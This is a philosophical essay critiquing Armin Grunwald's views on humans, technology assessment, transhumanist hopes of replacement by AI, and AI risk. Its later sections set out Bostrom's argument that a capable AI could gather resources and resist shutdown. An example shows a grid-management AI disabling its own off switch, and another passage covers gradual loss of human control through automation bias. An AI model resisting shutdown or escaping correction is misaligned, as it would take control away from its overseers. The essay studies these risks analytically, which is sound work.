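Grunwald's position depends on something about people being non-technical. In 2021 he defined the non-technical as whatever cannot sensibly be compared with the performance of technical systems, such as law, ethics, love, trust and poetry. Such comparisons then miss the non-technical by definition, but the definition does not show that anything fits it. If law is non-technical because the comparison makes no sense, it would be circular for Grunwald to argue that the comparison makes no sense because law is non-technical.

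Grunwald's 2010 chapter offers a solution to this problem by defining the technical independently, as what follows rules and can be reproduced. A technical rule specifies what to do whenever a certain situation arises, and engineers test it by restoring the situation and trying again. Nobody can restore a historical situation. On this definition, the non-technical is whatever is spontaneous or unrepeatable.

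This avoids the circle, but it makes bureaucracies and marching soldiers partly technical, and law too, since courts are supposed to treat like cases alike. Grunwald accepts in that chapter that the boundary is fluid and that societies can move it. Elsewhere, however, he invokes a difference in kind between people and machines, which a fluid boundary running through human life does not provide. Nobody can rerun a human life from the same starting point, but that may only show the limits of experiments.

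Some of his examples have also become less convincing. He wrote in 2021 that digital technology cannot debate the meaning of justice or devise utopias, but chatbots now write arguments about justice and descriptions of utopias on request. Grunwald can still say that chatbots do not understand their own words, though he would then need an argument like Müller's about computation and meaning.

Functionalists deny that humans and machines differ in kind. They hold that a machine with the right organisation could think and decide in the full sense. For Grunwald, whether there is such a difference is perhaps the central question about humans and technology in the digital age. He has shown that the digital visionaries often assume their answer to it, but he has not proved his own.

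### Dignity without performance

Grunwald's claim about dignity does not depend on whether human thinking is a form of computation. He points to Kant, human rights and the German constitution, which give people dignity and rights regardless of what they achieve or can do. A newborn baby can do very little, and a patient with advanced dementia may struggle with arithmetic, but both have the same dignity as a chess champion. Their rights do not depend on performance, so a machine that outperformed them would not weaken those rights.

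Some philosophers would object that moral status does depend on capacities such as self-awareness. Grunwald is open to this objection because he also cites Kant's idea that human beings can give laws to themselves, which sounds like a capacity. That dispute over the basis of moral status would exist without computers. The dignity claim also does not reserve dignity for human beings. If humans and machines turned out not to differ in kind, people would have to ask whether some machines had dignity too.

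### What he asks of technology assessment

Technology assessors have a "blind spot" about human beings, but they still hold an image of the human, which they seldom state. In his July 2026 article, Grunwald infers it from their commitments to democracy, which implies that people are political beings, and to human rights, which implies that people are equal. They also assume that people can recognise mistakes, deliberate and change course. Grunwald stresses that this is an ideal, not a description of how people behave. He compares the field to Sisyphus, who keeps pushing the stone uphill although it will probably roll back down.

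Grunwald asks assessors to look for hidden assumptions about people in forecasts, such as those of the digital visionaries, and bring them into public debate. He also asks them to examine popular accounts of what human beings are, from Harari's *homo deus* ("god-man") to *homo digitalis*, the human being as a calculating machine. This would require interpretive methods from philosophy, because assessors cannot measure an image of the human as they would an emission. They would have to treat such images as products of history that may serve power or ideology.

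Grunwald wants technology assessors to apply the same scrutiny to their own image of human beings. This could be awkward for the Bundestag's advisers, because their contract requires ideological neutrality and a belief in free and equal citizens is not neutral. But they already rely on that belief, and politicians can question it only if the advisers disclose that they do.

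## Replacement by AI and the hope of salvation through technology

In *Technische Zukunft des Menschen?*, Grunwald also criticises a claim about where history is heading. As he describes them, digital visionaries and transhumanists think that humanity's mission is to make itself superfluous. The argument he attributes to them has five steps:

1. Digital technology already outperforms people at many things. It finds patterns in huge amounts of data that people would miss, and in 1997 a computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match.
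2. The technology keeps improving, so it will soon be better than people at everything, and eventually perfect.
3. People have defects that they cannot cure, including selfishness and mortality.
4. History is heading towards a technically perfect civilisation, and humanity's task is to bring it about.
5. People should therefore step aside when the machines are ready, and be glad to do so.

In his 2019 lecture, Grunwald described this conclusion as passing the baton of history to "our digital children".

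The first two steps are forecasts, and they could come true even if nobody welcomed them. In the fourth step, technology stops being a means and becomes the goal of history. Grunwald objects that anyone who claims to know the meaning of history claims the viewpoint of an all-knowing God. This is a good objection, because no test of a machine's abilities could show that history has a purpose. Someone who accepted the first three steps could just as well conclude that people should use the machines for their own ends, or stop building them.

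In his 2021 chapter, Grunwald describes improvement in transhumanism as practically a duty and links this to Friedrich Nietzsche's Zarathustra, who teaches that man is something to be overcome. Such a duty would be hard to reconcile with Grunwald's consent condition, since anyone who declined an implant would be doing wrong. But he quotes no transhumanist who asserts it. The Transhumanist Declaration of 1998 claims a moral right to enhancement for those who want it. De Grey comes closer when he treats doubt about anti-ageing research as complicity in murder, though that would be a duty to support the research, not to take the treatment.

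Grunwald makes four objections to the hope that technology will bring about a perfect world.

### Unintended harm

Two centuries of technical progress have brought climate change, species loss and wasted resources along with the benefits. Some people remark, almost cynically, that we need new technology mainly to cope with the effects of the old. Grunwald adds that the remedies will have side effects too. Anyone who promises paradise must explain how technology will come to bring benefits without harm, and he has found no such explanation.

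This view goes back to Grunwald's years in the software industry. In the interview *Technology Assessment and Ethics of Technology?* (Grunwald and Frigo, 2026), he recalls working on luggage-handling software for a new airport and starting to study philosophy as a counterweight. He read *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, in which Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno argue that the pursuit of reason and progress can produce new forms of domination. He thinks that having both software and philosophy in mind at the same time may have led him to reflect on the ambivalence of technology.

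A visionary could concede that technology won't bring paradise but reply that its benefits can far outweigh its side effects, as they did when vaccination eradicated smallpox. A bolder visionary could say that a superhuman intelligence would foresee the side effects that people overlook. Grunwald could answer that this intelligence would itself be a technology, so its makers would have to deal with its side effects before they could rely on its advice. His objection undermines the promise of paradise, but it does not show that a more technical future would be worse than the present.

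### The spade

Grunwald calls the superiority of digital technology trivial, because people invent tools to do things better than they can themselves. Cranes lift heavier loads and trains carry more goods. In the 2019 lecture, he argued that saying the future belongs to digital technology because it is better is like saying the future belongs to the spade because it digs better holes than the human hand.

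A spade needs someone to hold it and decide where to dig. An excavator replaces many diggers but still needs a driver. If one system could drive the excavator, design the building and choose the site, it would be much less clear what was left for people to do.

In his July 2026 article, Grunwald discusses the nineteenth-century philosopher Ernst Kapp, who saw tools as more powerful copies of human organs, as in the series from hand to spade to excavator. Grunwald suggests that calculators, computers and AI extend this series to calculation and problem-solving. But people use problem-solving to invent and direct all their other tools. He almost concedes this in 2021, when he calls learning perhaps the central condition for humanity's rise to dominance on Earth and writes that AI is taking it over. The spade example shows that being better than people at one task does not entitle a technology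 to replace them, but it offers little reassurance about a technology that might become better at nearly everything.

### Who writes the code

Grunwald rejects the common view of digitalisation as a speeding train that nobody can stop or steer. He argues that no mysterious force pulls technology towards a goal, because people write every line of code and build the hardware it runs on. These people work for companies, public institutions or secret services, and they have values and interests.

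Grunwald also concludes too quickly that people with interests cannot create objective algorithms. A butcher who wants to make money can still have accurate scales. His point is stronger when a system has to weigh things that people value differently, such as need against waiting time when allocating public housing.

The claim about code is no longer true, because AI systems now write much of the code at leading AI companies. But people at those companies still decide what to build, so the values and interests Grunwald describes still shape the result.

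Even in 2021, the claim left out the role of training. Programmers write the code that trains a neural network, but the network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical values set by training. In *Humans and Machines* (2023), an opinion on AI that Grunwald helped to draft, the German Ethics Council acknowledges that even experts with complete access to the code cannot fully understand the strategies a system develops. People can therefore write all the code and still not know what the system will do. Grunwald's description of machine learning as "rudimentary" is also out of date, now that trained systems write software themselves.

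Human interests can also produce an outcome that none of the people involved wants. Suppose three companies would each prefer to develop AI more slowly, but each speeds up because it expects the others to. No company can solve this problem alone, even though no law of technology causes it. The German Ethics Council accepts that deliberate human choices operate alongside internal dynamics, especially economic ones. Grunwald likewise concedes in 2021 that technology can force people to adapt. His objection is still useful against fatalism, because if companies rather than a law of history drive the race, a government can regulate them.

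### Perfect technology

Perfect technology has never existed. Grunwald points out that devices only partly achieve their purposes, contain systematic errors and wear out. He sees no reason to expect digital technology to be different.

However, machines don't have to be perfect to replace people. If a program makes half as many mistakes as an insurance company's claims staff and costs much less, the company may buy it. Grunwald has an answer to people who expect technology to redeem them, but even if he is right, the claims staff may lose their jobs.

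Grunwald could accept this, since he has already granted that machines may one day outperform humans in every technical comparison. His scepticism rests mainly on the claim that superior machines would not make the end of humanity a goal worth pursuing, rather than on a forecast of what AI will be able to do. AI's progress since 2021 has made some of his statements obsolete but has not refuted that claim.

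### Salvation without God

Grunwald calls the hopes he criticises "techno-eschatological": they rest on the expectation that technology will redeem humanity from its defects and complete history. The term comes from eschatology, religious teaching about the last things, including the end of history. He draws several parallels with religion. Since the late nineteenth century, people have occasionally called engineers the priests of the technical age. Companies unveil new devices in temple-like settings, with the presenter in the role of a messiah. Visionaries describe algorithms as all-knowing, just and incorruptible, which are traditional attributes of God. "Ubiquitous computing", the plan to fill everyday surroundings with unobtrusive networked computers, reminds him of the medieval doctrine that God acts everywhere at once. Technological redemption has the further appeal that people could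 achieve it themselves, without depending on divine grace.

Grunwald suspects that these visions fill a gap left by the decline of religion. A later essay of his, "Technologie als Mythos?" ("Technology as myth?"), appeared in a collection whose foreword, *Vorwort* (2022), summarises his argument. According to the foreword, he attributes the desire for enhancement to people's belief that technology is superior and will end their real or supposed deficits. He also criticises "paradise engineering", the transhumanist philosopher David Pearce's term for abolishing suffering by technical means.

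The philosopher Oliver Müller, whose chapter follows Grunwald's in the 2021 collection, offers more support by tracing the transhumanist idea of a new human being back to the New Testament, where converts are told to put off the old self and put on the new. He also cites the writer Meghan O'Gieblyn, who turned from evangelical Christianity to transhumanism after a spiritual crisis and recognised many of the same promises in it. Müller quotes Harari, who writes that Silicon Valley's new religions promise "all the old prizes", including eternal life, but on earth.

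These parallels may explain why the visions appeal, but they do not show that the promises are false. People prayed for relief from pain long before anaesthetics provided it. The comparison would also count against people who warn that AI will destroy humanity, since they too predict an end of the world. Grunwald's explanation of the appeal is also uncertain. He says that few transhumanists are religious, but that could reflect the kind of people the movement attracts, and there is a Mormon Transhumanist Association. His case against salvation through technology rests on the four objections and does not need the parallels. He told his audience at a Catholic academy in 2019 that whether people need redemption at all is a matter of belief.

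### Losing control without anyone wanting it

Grunwald's objections are much less effective against people who expect machines to take over and are afraid of it. He mentions a widespread worry that algorithms might develop self-awareness and a will to power, and he considers such takeover stories highly speculative. But people could lose control of AI even if it had neither. The best-known argument for this comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which Grunwald cites. In outline:

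1. A system can be very good at achieving goals without having good goals.
2. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, and harder to achieve after someone has switched the system off.
3. A sufficiently capable system would therefore tend to gather resources and avoid being switched off, even if nobody had asked it to.
4. If its goals differed from what people wanted and it was more capable than they were, they might be unable to correct it.

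If an electricity company instructed an AI system to prevent power cuts above all else, disabling its own off switch would serve that goal, because switching the system off would increase the risk of a power cut. The system could do this without feeling anything or wanting control for its own sake. Even if machines only calculate, as Grunwald argues, their calculations could still leave engineers unable to switch them off.

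The third step is the most uncertain. A trained system may not pursue one fixed goal, and developers can train it to accept being switched off. Nobody knows how reliable such training would be in a system more capable than its trainers. Grunwald's own premises, that technology always has unintended effects and never works perfectly, give some reason for concern.

The argument had also appeared in German well before his 2021 chapter. In *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a discussion paper for an effective altruism foundation, Mannino, Althaus and colleagues (2015) argued that people should take AI risks of this magnitude very seriously even if they are improbable. Nordmann would object that the mere possibility of enormous harm can be used to justify almost anything. That is a fair warning, but it is a reason to estimate the probability of the risk rather than ignore it.

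### Bostrom and the transhumanists

Grunwald does not represent Bostrom well. Near the beginning of the 2021 chapter, he cites *Superintelligence* for the "Great Singularity", in which humanity's future lies in disappearing in favour of its technology. Bostrom wrote the book largely as a warning about losing control. He also avoided the word "singularity", complaining that it had acquired an almost millenarian aura. He compares one possible future, full of economic and technological marvels but with nobody left to enjoy them, to a "Disneyland without children". Grunwald's second citation is more accurate because it comes in a passage about people's fears. In the 2019 lecture, however, he names Bostrom and Kurzweil together and then explains that the end of humanity would be cause for joy from a techno-eschatological perspective, so a listener could easily have thought Bostrom looked forward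 to it.

Oliver Müller also argues that transhumanism ultimately aims at humanity's self-abolition. He quotes Bostrom's 2003 description of human nature as a "half-baked beginning" that people can learn to remould. But the same essay lists global security, which includes avoiding extinction, among the basic conditions of the transhumanist project. Müller's argument works only if sufficiently altered people would no longer be human in the sense that matters. Kurzweil would reject that premise, because he expects people to merge with their machines and regards the result as a continuation of human civilisation.

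Leading transhumanists such as Bostrom and Kurzweil therefore want humanity to improve, perhaps without limit, rather than abdicate. Others have come closer to defending abdication. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future robots humanity's "mind children" and thought that people should eventually make way for them. The AI researcher Richard Sutton argued in a 2023 talk that humanity should prepare for AI to succeed it rather than fear this. Grunwald's 2021 chapter mentions neither, although both fit his description much better than Bostrom does.

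### Grunwald on the risks of AI

Since 2023, Grunwald has focused on a slower loss of control. When the Ethics Council published its opinion that March, he said that people must keep the last word and warned of a "creeping loss of human autonomy and freedom", according to Helmholtz's *KIT Expert on Current Topic of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He was particularly worried about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's result more than human judgement. He also wanted each application assessed separately, without utopian expectations or fears of humanity's demise. He saw considerable potential for AI to improve human decisions in medicine, education and administration.

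The German Ethics Council explains how this loss of control could happen. A rule may limit an AI system to advising a doctor or an official, but if they nearly always accept its advice, the system gradually takes over the decision, even though the rule has not changed and nobody intended this. So Grunwald already accepts that people can lose control without a conscious machine and without anyone wanting it. In his account they could still take it back, whereas Bostrom worries that a more capable system might prevent them.

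The Council's definitions make this second danger easy to overlook. The Council defines "strong" AI as AI that has mental states, insight and emotions, and treats its arrival as a qualitative leap. It defines "broad" AI as AI that can simulate human abilities in many fields, and holds that this differs from narrow AI only by degree. The electricity company's system would need no mental states to disable its switch, so it could be dangerous even if it were only broad AI.

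Grunwald's institute, ITAS, has studied the larger risk that AI could escape control and threaten humanity's existence. Its project page *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence* describes research in 2024 and 2025 by a team that did not include Grunwald. The team planned to review the literature, survey experts in several rounds and interview some of them. In a 2024 interview, the project leader, Reinhard Heil, had already discussed with the science-fiction author Karl von Wendt whether uncontrollable AI could endanger humanity or severely limit its potential. According to the interview's introduction, the subject was long confined to science fiction but had become politically controversial, especially since the success of ChatGPT.

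### Who should decide?

Grunwald prefers to judge applications one by one, even when people hand decisions over entirely. According to Helmholtz, Grunwald said in 2023 that even complete delegation to AI can serve human autonomy, provided that the system does not discriminate, that it leaves room for the human side of the individual case, and that machines do not decide people's fates without expert human control.

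Someone might want AI to make decisions because they expect people to live better as a result. Technology would then still be a means to that end, so this kind of delegation differs from the replacement Grunwald attacks. Even his digital politician would work under guidelines set by the Bundestag.

However, expert control of individual decisions may not be enough to keep people in charge. A government could let AI assess benefit claims, rank applicants for public posts and draft the budget, with an expert checking each result. If it delegated enough of these tasks, it would have handed much of governing to AI, even if an official still signed every decision.
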